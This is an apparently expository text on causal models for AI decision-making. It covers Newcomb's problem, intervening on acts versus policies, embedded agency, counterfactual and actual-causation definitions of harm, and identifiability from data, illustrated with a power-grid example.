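A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left the box empty.

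The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem has a node for the agent's disposition, with arrows to the choice and the prediction. The choice and the prediction each have an arrow to the payout. The disposition confounds the choice and the prediction, which have no arrow between them. The agent assigns probability p to the million already being there.

| Calculation | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
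| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition on the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Intervene on the act | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Intervene on the policy | $990,000 | $11,000 |

An agent using evidential decision theory conditions on the act and takes one box, while an agent using causal decision theory intervenes on the act and takes both. The agent's choice can't change whether the money is already in the box, so taking both pays $1,000 more whatever p is. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave as millionaires. A causal decision theorist can answer that the two groups faced different boxes, and that those who took both and found one empty would have left with nothing if they had taken only that box.

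Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, think much of this debate is misplaced. They think both camps can use the same rule, which is to condition on what one does and maximise expected utility. The camps disagree over whether to condition on the event of taking one box or on an intervention that brings it about. Stern reconstructs the reasoning in *The Chances of Choices*. An intervention is a cause of the act that has no causes within the model, so it is statistically independent of everything it does not affect, including the prediction. Conditioning on it therefore gives the causal theorist's answer.

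But the agent has good reason to think that the predictor can foresee its choice, and hence that its choice is not an intervention. Stern suggests that the two-boxer could reply that only interventions are genuine choices, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that "intervention" is a technical term, and that an agent can face a genuine choice even if there is no event do(A=x) distinct from the act itself.

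An agent may also be unsure whether its choice is an intervention, a case Stern considers in *Decision and Intervention*. If the agent assigns probability q to its choice being an intervention and averages over the two possibilities, the expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by (1 − q) × $979,000 − q × $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better only if the agent is more than about 99.9% sure that it is intervening. Stern's two-boxer avoids this requirement by leaving out the cases in which the choice isn't an intervention, and the result depends entirely on that step.

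Stern finds two gaps in the argument that remain even if every choice is an intervention. One arises when the agent has information about a later effect of its act. Suppose a reliable oracle tells the grid program in the morning that an overload will occur today. By the figures in the previous section, the probability that the day is hot is then 72% if the program orders the line out for maintenance and 81% if it orders the line kept in service. A program that assigns lower utility to hot days would have a reason to order maintenance, even though maintenance doesn't cool the air.

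The other gap arises when an agent is unsure which causal model is right. In Stern's example, one meteorologist gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai an 80% chance each, and another gives each 40%. Both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts them equally starts at 60% for bad air and should move to 67% on seeing rain in New Orleans, because the rain is evidence for the first meteorologist's model. An agent's own act can be evidence in the same way if its candidate models disagree about how likely it is to choose that act. To prevent this, Stern requires that the chances never favour one option over another. The choice then can't be evidence for one model over another, but the requirement is a strong claim about what choosing is.

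### Intervening on the policy

A different response is to change the variable that the agent sets. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives each variable a parent that represents its mechanism. For a decision, this parent is the decision rule, or policy, and the predictor's forecast depends on it. Setting the act cuts the arrow from policy to act and leaves the forecast unchanged, whereas setting the policy changes both the act and the forecast. The policy can also be an ordinary variable with its own causes. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) models a learning agent as a network over time in which each policy depends on the previous policy, the last action and its reward.

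In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. MacDermott and colleagues represent this as an intervention on the policy. The agent doesn't condition on what it has observed, and the intervention changes the function's output wherever it is computed.

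The theories lead to different choices in two variants of Newcomb's problem. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to take just that box when it is visibly full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

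| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent version | Twin dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal (set the act) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Evidential (condition on the act) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Set the policy, physical causes only | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent version, evidential and causal agents average $11,000 because they would take both boxes if they saw the million, so they rarely see it. Either would pay for a way to bind itself in advance to taking one box, which would raise the average to $990,010. An agent that evaluates policies gets that higher average without binding itself. The predictor has to forecast the policy rather than the act, because otherwise the act and the prediction depend on each other and the graph has a cycle.

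The approaches also differ in how their probabilities could be learned. An experimenter can estimate the effect of an act by assigning acts at random, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignments. To estimate the effect of a physical policy, the experimenter can assign decision rules at random. For functional decision theory, MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to find out what would happen if a function had a different output.

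These puzzles have an everyday counterpart. Suppose the operators of a factory near the grid study the program's habits and cut the factory's load on days when they expect maintenance. An overload on a mild day then has probability 0.06 if they expect the maintenance and 0.1 if they don't. A program that holds their forecast fixed will calculate no benefit from keeping a regular schedule. To include that benefit, its model needs a policy node with an arrow to the factory's load. If nothing in the environment responds to the policy, the best policy picks the best act in each situation, so comparing acts is enough.

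### Actions that do not set one variable cleanly

The program orders a crew to take the line out of service, but the crew may not arrive. The usual remedy is to add a variable for the order, with an arrow from it to the line, and to intervene on the order instead of the line. If crews carry out 80% of orders and the line otherwise stays in service, the chance of an overload after an order is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.074 = 21.5%.

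That calculation assumes that failures are independent of the weather. Suppose crews carry out 95% of orders on mild days and 45% on hot ones. The overall success rate is still 80%, but the chance of an overload falls to 18.1%, because most failures happen on hot days, when carrying out an order would be dangerous. A single success rate is not enough to predict the outcome if whatever makes an action fail also affects that outcome.

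An order can affect several variables. The earlier order that pulled a crew away from cooling the transformers needs a second arrow, from the order to cooling. Suppose the probability of an overload on a hot day with the line out is 0.8 without cooling, instead of 0.6. If the order always succeeds, the risk is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%, not 25%. A clean intervention on the order accounts for both effects, but only because somebody knew about the second and added it to the model.

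Other actions only shift probabilities. If the program advises operators to avoid the heat, and they cut their maintenance on hot days from 10% to 5%, one row of the line's table changes and the daily risk of overload drops from 11.4% to 10.8%. If an action changes a rule that other agents know about, their tables may change too. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. He can change his habits if someone replaces the grass with a type that needs less water, but not if the replacement comes after his policy is fixed.

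*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) identifies a risk in this flexibility. Under a natural definition, an action counts as a given intervention if it sets the targeted variables' tables as the intervention specifies, changes no other table and introduces no new dependencies. This definition is circular. Suppose the program orders the line out and overloads are more common than the model predicted. The order must then have changed the overload table too, so by definition it wasn't do(line = out), and the result doesn't count against the model. Under this definition, no action could ever prove the model wrong. If the definition admits only actions that cut a variable off from all its causes, a model can fail a test, but merely shifting a variable's probabilities no longer counts as an intervention. To learn from its mistakes, an agent should decide which intervention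 each of its commands stands for before it sees the results.

### Holtman's learning world and planning world

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, uses two diagrams to separate acting from computing. One shows the learning world, where the agent acts. At each step, the state of the environment and the agent's action determine the next state, and the agent records what happened. A learning system uses this record to produce a function L that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

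The planning world exists only inside the agent's computer. The agent rebuilds it at every step, starting from the current state, with L in place of the true environment and a reward for each simulated step. It finds the policy that earns the most reward there, takes that policy's first action in the learning world and records the result. The agent can freely vary the policy in the planning world, and no arrow leads to that policy from the agent's hardware or past, so the choice is an intervention by construction.

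A designer can use two diagrams to make the planning world differ from reality on purpose. One of Holtman's agents plans only N steps ahead, although it will act indefinitely. It therefore never starts a project whose benefits come only after N steps, which makes it easier to supervise. With N = 1, the grid program would ignore the damage that an overload causes the next day.

The construction doesn't guarantee that L contains causal effects. If the record leaves out something that influenced both past actions and their results, L will represent the correlation between them as an effect. A planner that has watched many rounds of Newcomb's problem without seeing the predictions may learn that a million dollars follows one-boxing, and will then take one box, even though its diagram represents the choice as free.

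### An agent inside the world it models

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object to modeling an agent as acting on the world from outside. They compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen, touches only the controller and can hold the entire game in mind. A real agent is made of the same stuff as its environment and is smaller than it, and the action it will choose is a fact about that environment.

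An agent that knows its own code may be able to work out what it will do. It then can't evaluate every action by conditioning on it, because an action it is sure not to take has probability zero, which makes that action's expected utility 0/0. An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent choosing between a $5 and a $10 note. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it proves "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It then takes the $5, which makes the statement true, since in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. So the bad proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

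The do-operator avoids both problems. It never divides by the probability of the action, and do(take the $10) gives $10 whatever the agent's code would have done. This works only because somebody has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which Demski and Garrabrant call most of the work. Random exploration doesn't fully replace that step, because it shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The agent might get away with stealing at random, but it would not be hired if it were disposed to steal.

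Holtman responds by reading the diagrams as a specification. A diagram in which the agent's policy can't change is false as a description of a physical computer, but engineers can treat it as a requirement to keep that part of the machine from changing. His planning worlds also don't model the agent's own computations, so the agent never tries to prove what it will do. This addresses the problem of the two notes reasonably well, but other parts of the environment can still predict the agent.

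Treating an agent's choice as an intervention also doesn't solve the problem that an agent smaller than the world can't hold an exact model of it. The true environment therefore isn't among the hypotheses the agent considers. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent may then fail to identify the causal structure, among other problems. Holtman requires only that the learned model L be a good enough approximation by some test chosen for the application, and such a test can miss rare situations.

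Forecasts can also change what they describe. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will soon be worthless, and the company then goes bankrupt. A modeller can handle this by treating the forecast as an action with effects of its own, but that doesn't always produce an accurate forecast. Demski and Garrabrant describe a road crew that looks at every map of the planned route and builds the road to prove the map wrong.

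The grid program would have a simpler version of the problem if its computer drew power from the grid. A plan for maintenance on days 0 and 1 can be completed only if the program is still running on day 1, but an overload on day 0 might shut the program down. The model then needs a variable for whether the program is running, with an arrow to it from the overload and an arrow from it to the next day's order.

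## Defining and measuring harm in a causal model

An agent that can forecast the effects of an action still needs to tell which are harmful. The simplest approach is to mark some variables in the model as harm variables, decide which of their values are bad, and compute the probability of a bad value after the action, P(H = bad | do(action)). If overload is the harm variable, ordering the line out regardless of the weather has a 25% probability of harm.

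That figure includes overloads that would have happened anyway, and the order itself adds only 17.6 percentage points. But even this difference can understate the harm. Suppose a switching operation cuts power to 100 towns that would have kept it and preserves power in 100 others that would have lost it. The number of towns without power stays the same, but the operation has left 100 towns worse off.

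### Comparing an outcome with its alternative

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. If an agent took action a in circumstances x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = the sum over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

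Here ā is a baseline action, y* is an outcome that might have followed it, and U is the utility of the person affected. For each outcome that the baseline might have produced in this particular case, the formula measures how much better off the person would have been. The max replaces negative differences with zero, so cases in which the action helped don't cancel cases in which it hurt. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. To judge an action in advance, the agent averages the harm over the action's possible outcomes.

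The main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. In the model, three independent traits determine each patient's outcome. Half of patients would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
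| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovers | 80% | 80% |
| Recovers, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Dies, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Dies either way | 20% | 10% |

The two treatments have equal recovery rates, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason. They also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the baseline. That difference is 30 points for both treatments, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no preference between them.

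### Why the definition needs a structural causal model

The formula needs the probability of an outcome under the baseline, given what happened under a different action. The tables of a causal Bayesian network don't contain this information, but a structural causal model does, because each variable in it is a function of its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects the variable. To answer a counterfactual question, we use the observed outcome to work out what the noise could have been, replace the action, and recompute the outcome with the same noise. For example, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the probability that a patient who went untreated and died would have survived with treatment as P(Y_{X←1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).

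Two structural models can predict the same result for every intervention but differ on who was harmed. Suppose each day on the grid has a hidden strain score, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In model A, an overload occurs whenever the score is below the entry in the overload table. On a hot day, a score below 0.2 causes an overload whether the line is in or out, and a score between 0.2 and 0.6 causes one only if the line is out. Model B is the same when the line is out, but when the line is in, the highest scores cause an overload (above 0.8 on hot days and above 0.98 on mild ones). This could happen if the line itself is the weak point when it is in service, and its neighbours are the weak point when it is out.

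| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overload, line out | 25% | 25% |
| Overload, line in | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Maintenance causes an overload | 17.6% | 25% |
| Maintenance prevents an overload | 0% | 7.4% |

An experimenter who sets the line and records overloads can never tell the models apart, because the line is either in or out on any one day. The experimenter would also need to know the mechanism, such as which component fails.

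An agent that doesn't know the right structural model can still put an upper bound on the harm. When the action and the outcome have two values each, the harm is at most the probability of a bad outcome under the action or the probability of a good outcome under the baseline, whichever is smaller. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that uses this bound in place of the true harm will never be less cautious than its designer intended. But the bound can be loose. It is 20% for both treatments, so it hides the difference between them that the definition of harm was meant to capture.

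How much the missing knowledge matters depends on how risky the baseline is. The harm equals the probability of a bad outcome under the action, minus the probability that the outcome would be bad under both the action and the baseline. The second probability can't exceed the baseline's risk, so the uncertainty about harm on the grid is at most 7.4 percentage points. For a disaster that almost never happens under the baseline, interventional probabilities alone determine the harm almost exactly. The structural model matters most where bad outcomes are common even under the baseline, as in medicine.

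*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical program that correctly predicts how each of two treatments affects blood pressure and health. The paper gives two models that agree on all these effects but differ when patients also take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The two treatments then succeed 20% and 80% of the time under one model, and 80% and 40% of the time under the other. Someone who has seen only the program's past choices and their results can't tell which model it uses. The paper shows that the same limit applies to how much harm the program expects its actions to cause.

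### Why outcome statistics can't replace harm

Richens and colleagues prove that scoring outcomes more carefully, for instance by penalising a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1, cannot always replace counterfactuals. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. For any factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions after which maximising that objective can lead to strictly harmful actions. The theorem requires a baseline and two other actions, none of which is so good or bad in itself that the outcome makes no difference to the ranking.

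An example with two hospitals shows the idea behind the proof. Both treatments have identical recovery rates in both hospitals, but treatment 1 kills some patients who would have recovered untreated in one hospital, while treatment 2 does so in the other. A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both hospitals, so it can't favour the safer treatment in both. Retraining doesn't help, since the outcome data are the same.

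The theorem shows that such changes can occur, but not how often they do. An agent that computes counterfactual harm picks the right treatment in each hospital only if it has the right structural model for that hospital, and the outcome data can't supply that model.

The remedy itself is a harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ × h(a, x, y)

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0, the agent maximises expected utility. In general, it accepts an extra unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit, so at λ = 1 it requires at least two.

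Richens and colleagues applied this to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The baseline was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, small gains in average improvement came with large increases in harm. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, a dose with 2% less average improvement avoided 90% of the harm, and one with 0.2% less avoided half. These harm figures depend on how the model links a patient's response at one dose to the same patient's response at another. The trials provide no way to check this link because no patient takes two doses at once.

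Another agent penalised variation in the outcome and did no counterfactual reasoning. In the original model, it also chose low doses. In a modified model, the outcomes of untreated simulated patients varied a great deal, and higher doses reduced the variation. There the agent chose a dose that was less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest average improvement.

A second example shows the same weakness. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her software assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return her $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, whatever weight λ it gives the penalty. It shrinks or cancels the investment because it treats ordinary market swings as effects of its own actions. An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving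 the investment alone multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is below about 12, and makes the $10 trade when λ is higher.

### Harm as actual causation

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a rival definition with two main conditions. First, the person's outcome must be worse than a default utility, which is roughly what the person could reasonably expect. Second, the action, rather than some alternative, must be an actual cause of that outcome rather than a better one. An action is an actual cause if the outcome would have been different under the alternative with some set of other variables, possibly empty, held at their actual values.

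Holding variables fixed matters in cases of preemption, where one cause produces an effect before another can. Suppose maintenance causes an overload that cuts off a hospital's power at noon, and a storm at one o'clock would have cut it off anyway. A model with a single variable for "the hospital loses power today" gives the maintenance a counterfactual harm of zero. Beckers and colleagues would hold fixed the fact that the storm did not cut the power, since it was already off when the storm arrived. With that fact fixed, the hospital would have kept its power without the maintenance, so the maintenance harmed it. In their own example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack, and it seems wrong to conclude that the drone harmed nobody.

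Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by measuring harm along selected paths of the graph. They leave out the path on which the maintenance prevents the storm from doing damage. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever chooses the paths can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is ambiguous. In one of their cases, a thief takes $1 from Bob just before another thief would have taken $2. In another, somebody shoots a prisoner dead to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal model, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and some philosophers would say that the shooter did not harm the prisoner. Beckers and colleagues could also separate the cases by giving the two victims different default utilities, but the modeller would have to choose those utilities too.

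A dynamic model solves part of the problem. With hourly time slices, the hospital's power supply from noon to one o'clock is a separate harm variable, and comparing it with the baseline shows that the hospital lost one hour of power because of the maintenance, which seems a fair measure of the harm. But if the bombing made the refugees die an hour earlier than they otherwise would have, the same comparison would count only one lost hour of life, which seems far too little.

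The rival definition, based on actual causation, can also count an action as harmful when it seems not to be. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch the river. One will shoot if the soldier's officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, but he would have died either way. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, however, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier under the rival definition.

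I expect the plain comparison to be the better starting point for an agent comparing plans, since it measures the difference the plan makes. But it permits an agent to do something terrible if somebody else was about to do it anyway. Designers who want to rule that out need to use either actual causation or selected paths, at least for actions that injure people directly.

### Choosing the baseline

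Both definitions need a standard of comparison. If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he might have given to Robin, Robin is worse off than he could have been, but few people would call that harm. More would if Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with tipping. A waiter who gets no tip has a stronger claim to have been harmed in the United States than in countries where nobody expects one.

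In the grid example, we could judge an order to take the line out of service regardless of the weather against three natural baselines. The table uses model A, in which maintenance never prevents an overload.

| Baseline | Overload under the baseline | Harm from the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing nothing (line stays in) | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| The operators' usual practice | 11.4% | 13.6% |
| A norm: maintenance on mild days only | 13% | 12% |

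In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object to using "no treatment" as the baseline for harm, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. They compare each treatment with all the alternatives and take recovery as the default. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms the 16% who die but would have survived treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8). Richens and colleagues answer that this holds a doctor to the best possible choice for each patient, even when that choice depends on traits nobody can see. Medicine usually compares a drug with a placebo, and by that standard treatment 1 harms no one.

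If the baseline is the normal or approved action, a doctor who follows the guidelines and causes a fatal allergic reaction counts as doing no harm. Richens and colleagues say that this is trivially true of any action compared with itself, and that somebody asking about the drug's dangers should choose "no treatment" as the baseline. That is reasonable, but the agent can't be left to choose the baseline, because it could then make almost any action look harmless.

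Leaving an alternative out of the model can also make an action look better than it is. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, suffers minor injuries. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, steering into the fence prevented a worse crash. But Bob claims that he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, steering into the fence was the worse choice.

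When an agent acts repeatedly, we also have to specify where the comparison with the baseline starts. For sequential decisions, Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting a harm penalty at every step, based on comparing the chosen action with the default action from the current state. Suppose each day of damaged equipment counts as one unit of harm. Under model A, the harm from one day of maintenance is then the 0.37 extra days of damage calculated earlier. The step-by-step penalty counts only the 0.088 from the first day. After that, it compares both actions from the same damaged equipment, so it leaves out the remaining three quarters of the harm. To count all of it, the agent must compare the whole future after its action with the whole future after the baseline.

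### Widespread harm

An agent may need to know how many people an action could harm at once. Let N be the number of harm variables with bad values. The probability of widespread harm is P(N ≥ k | do(action)) for some threshold k. To exclude people who would have suffered anyway, N can count only those who end up worse off than under the baseline. In either version, the probability depends on the joint distribution of the harm variables, which determines how likely they are to take bad values together.

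For example, two actions might each threaten the power supply of 1,000 towns, none of which would otherwise lose power. The first action cuts power to each town independently with probability 0.01. The second has a single 0.01 chance of cutting power to all of them.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk to each town | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number cut off | 10 | 10 |
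| Chance that no town is cut off | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that 100 or more are cut off | below 1 in 10^60 | 1% |

The independent action almost certainly cuts off some towns, usually between 4 and 16. The shared-failure action usually cuts off none, but occasionally blacks out all of them. Each town's individual risk is the same under both actions, so we can't see this difference by looking at those risks alone.

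Several published methods of adding up harm therefore miss it. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) studies how people judge the spread of risk by summing w(p) over individuals, where p is each person's probability of harm and the function w exaggerates small probabilities. Both actions score 1,000 × w(0.01). Beckers and colleagues add a penalty if the average harm to some identifiable group exceeds the population average by a set amount. This can protect a poor neighbourhood from bearing all the risk, but the penalty doesn't apply here because every group faces the same 1% risk.

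A causal graph does capture this difference, because it shows whether the towns share a cause, here a single transformer, or each have their own switch, just as it showed that the hospital and the pumping station depended on the same overload. In practice, each town's risk is likely to come from both shared and separate causes, and even a small shared part accounts for most of the chance of a large blackout. If a tenth of each town's risk comes from the transformer, the chance of losing 100 or more towns is about 0.1%. An agent whose model omitted the transformer would still predict each town's risk correctly, but would put the chance of a large blackout at practically zero.

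### Decision rules

Suppose the agent can also choose a third action, which is certain to cut off exactly 12 towns. Each town cut off lowers an action's score by one unit, and the benefits of the three actions add 25, 30 and 28 units respectively. Doing nothing is the baseline and scores zero.

| Rule | Independent failures | Shared failure | 12 towns for certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm | 10 | 10 | 12 |
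| Benefit minus harm | 15 | **20** | 16 |
| Benefit minus twice the harm (λ = 1) | 5 | **10** | 4 |
| Benefit minus harm, with a 0.1% cap on losing 100 or more | 15 | Forbidden | **16** |
| Benefit minus twice the harm, with the same cap | **5** | Forbidden | 4 |

An agent that only minimises expected harm always does nothing, because doing nothing is the baseline and so has zero harm by definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a doctor chooses between medication that keeps a patient stable and surgery that cures the patient but has a small risk of death. If the patient's present condition is the default, minimising expected harm favours the medication. Beckers and colleagues see this as sensible caution when a good enough option exists, but the same choice would follow even if the surgery's risk of death were one in a million.

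Harm aversion allows benefits to count, and it is central to a dispute in medicine that Beckers and colleagues describe. Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive. Mueller and Pearl want harm to weigh more than benefit, which amounts to choosing a λ above zero. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 40% and a harm of 10%, so the usual rule prefers it to no treatment, while a harm-averse rule does so only if λ is below 3.

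But no value of λ makes the agent prefer independent failures to the shared one, because their expected harms are equal. In the table, raising λ above 2 only makes the agent reject all three actions. To discourage large disasters specifically, the penalty has to grow faster than the number of victims. A penalty of N², for instance, averages about 110 for independent failures, 144 for the certain loss and 10,000 for the shared failure.

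A cap on the probability of disaster achieves something similar without assigning disaster a numerical penalty. It should apply to harm relative to the baseline, not to outcomes. If storms alone had a 0.5% chance of blacking out 100 towns, a 0.1% cap on outcomes would forbid doing nothing, along with any other action that didn't bring the risk within the cap. The 100-town threshold is also crude, since an action certain to black out 99 towns passes. And the agent has to estimate very small probabilities, which takes a lot of computation if done by sampling.

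The risks allowed by caps on single actions also add up. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a large blackout, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. To limit the total risk, a designer has to set one cap for a whole plan or period and count the risk from every decision toward it.

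## Learning the effects of actions from data

In the calculations above, the causal graph and its tables were given. In practice an agent has to learn them, either from records of what others did or by acting and seeing what follows. Records are the safer source, but confounding can make them misleading. An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and passive observation are enough to compute it, and learning any other effect usually requires someone to act.

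### What watching can settle

Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting predictions about actions. Each rule depends on whether two variables are connected in the graph. A chain of arrows or a common cause connects two variables until somebody observes the variable in the middle. A common effect connects its causes only if somebody observes it or a variable downstream of it.

Suppose an agent has already set some variables, so the arrows into them are gone, and it wants to predict Y.

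1. The agent can ignore an observation of Z if Z and Y are unconnected, given everything else it knows.
2. Setting Z and observing Z give the same prediction if Z and Y would be unconnected without the arrows out of Z.
3. The agent can ignore an action on Z if Z and Y would be unconnected without the arrows into Z. (Those arrows stay if Z affects something the agent has observed.)

Proofs from 2006 show that the rules are complete. If they can't remove every "do" from a prediction, the effect isn't identifiable.

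In the grid, the effect of ordering the line out is identifiable when the records include the weather. We split the prediction into hot and mild days. Given the weather, rule 2 lets us replace the order with an observation that the line was out, because the weather was the only other connection between the line and overload. Rule 3 lets us ignore the order when we calculate the probability of a hot day. The records contain both remaining quantities, which give the same 25% as before.

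Now suppose nobody recorded the weather. The line was out on 38% of days, and 5.3% of all days had both an outage and an overload. Nobody observed what would have happened with the line out on the other 62%. If none of those days would have had an overload, the risk with the line out is 5.3%, and if all of them would have, it is 67.3%. By the same reasoning, the risk with the line in is between 6.1% and 44.1%. Maintenance could therefore raise the risk by up to 61 percentage points or lower it by up to 39, and more records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

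A hidden common cause doesn't always prevent identification. Suppose the records show orders as well as outages. Operators order maintenance on 10% of hot days and 50% of mild ones, as before. Whatever the weather, the line goes out on 80% of days with an order and, because of random faults, on 10% of days without one.

| | Overload, from the records | Overload, by intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
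| Maintenance ordered | 11.8% | 21.5% |
| No order | 12.0% | 9.2% |

We can use the same records to correct the bias that makes orders look harmless. Among days with an order, whether the line went out was a matter of luck, so comparing those days works like a small experiment. Overloads occurred on 13.9% of them with the line out and 3.4% with it in. Among days without an order, the figures were 31.8% and 9.8%. Weighting the two groups by their share of days (38% and 62%) gives the overload risks caused by having the line out or in, 25% and 7.4%, without any weather data. With the 80% success rate, these give the same 21.5% risk for an order as the earlier calculation.

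This is the "front-door" graph, an example in *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (2023), which reviews the ID algorithm, a standard method for deciding such questions. The algorithm takes a query and a graph in which a two-headed arrow stands for each hidden common cause, and it returns either a formula or an obstacle called a hedge. The simplest hedge is an action and an outcome joined by both an ordinary arrow and a hidden common cause, as in the grid without weather records. The formula is reliable only if the graph is accurate. If crews mostly fail to carry out orders on hot days, outages are no longer random, and the front-door calculation gives the wrong answer.

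When an effect isn't identifiable, the operator can run an experiment. If the operator decides on maintenance by coin flip for 100 days, the weather no longer influences when the line is out for maintenance. The measured difference in risk would be around the true 17.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points. But the experiment would also cause about five more overloads than the usual practice, so recording the weather would have been better.

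Sometimes someone has already run the experiment on another system. Blondel and colleagues take a method for transferring results between systems that share a causal graph but differ in some tables, and adapt it to networks over time. In their example, one province has tested a traffic policy, and another with different tolls and truck traffic wants to predict its effect. Suppose an experiment on our grid found that, with the line out, the risk was 60% on hot days and 10% on mild ones. A neighbouring grid with heat on 60% of days should expect a risk of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%, rather than our grid's 25%. The method requires knowing which tables differ, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong prediction.

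### Hidden confounders in models over time

When a model repeats over time, it matters whether a hidden confounder stays within one time slice. In the two-road example, the weather affects traffic on both roads. If nobody records the weather, and one day's weather doesn't affect the next day's, it confounds only variables from the same day. Blondel and colleagues call this a static confounder. A dynamic confounder links variables in different slices.

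With static confounders only, the system returns to its usual transitions after the action, as in the earlier matrix forecasts, but the action's effect can still last. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the first road's traffic is either 0 or 1 each day. The probability that it will be 1 tomorrow is 0.95 if it is 0 today and 0.11 if it is 1 today. An intervention that raises traffic today therefore lowers expected traffic tomorrow and raises it the day after, and each day's effect is 0.84 times the size of the previous day's.

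With dynamic confounders, the transition probabilities can keep changing after an action. Suppose the grid's weather is hidden and persistent, so that a hot day follows a hot one 65% of the time and a mild one 15% of the time. In the records, maintenance is a sign of mild weather, so an overload occurs the day after maintenance 9.4% of the time. If an operator orders maintenance regardless of the weather, maintenance is no longer a sign of mild weather, and the figure is 11.4%. The difference can persist on later days, because damaged equipment the day after maintenance is evidence that the day of maintenance was hot, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether somebody ordered the maintenance.

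In this example, the visible variables no longer predict the hidden ones as they did in the records. The physics of the grid is unchanged, so an agent that could see the weather would find the same transitions every day.

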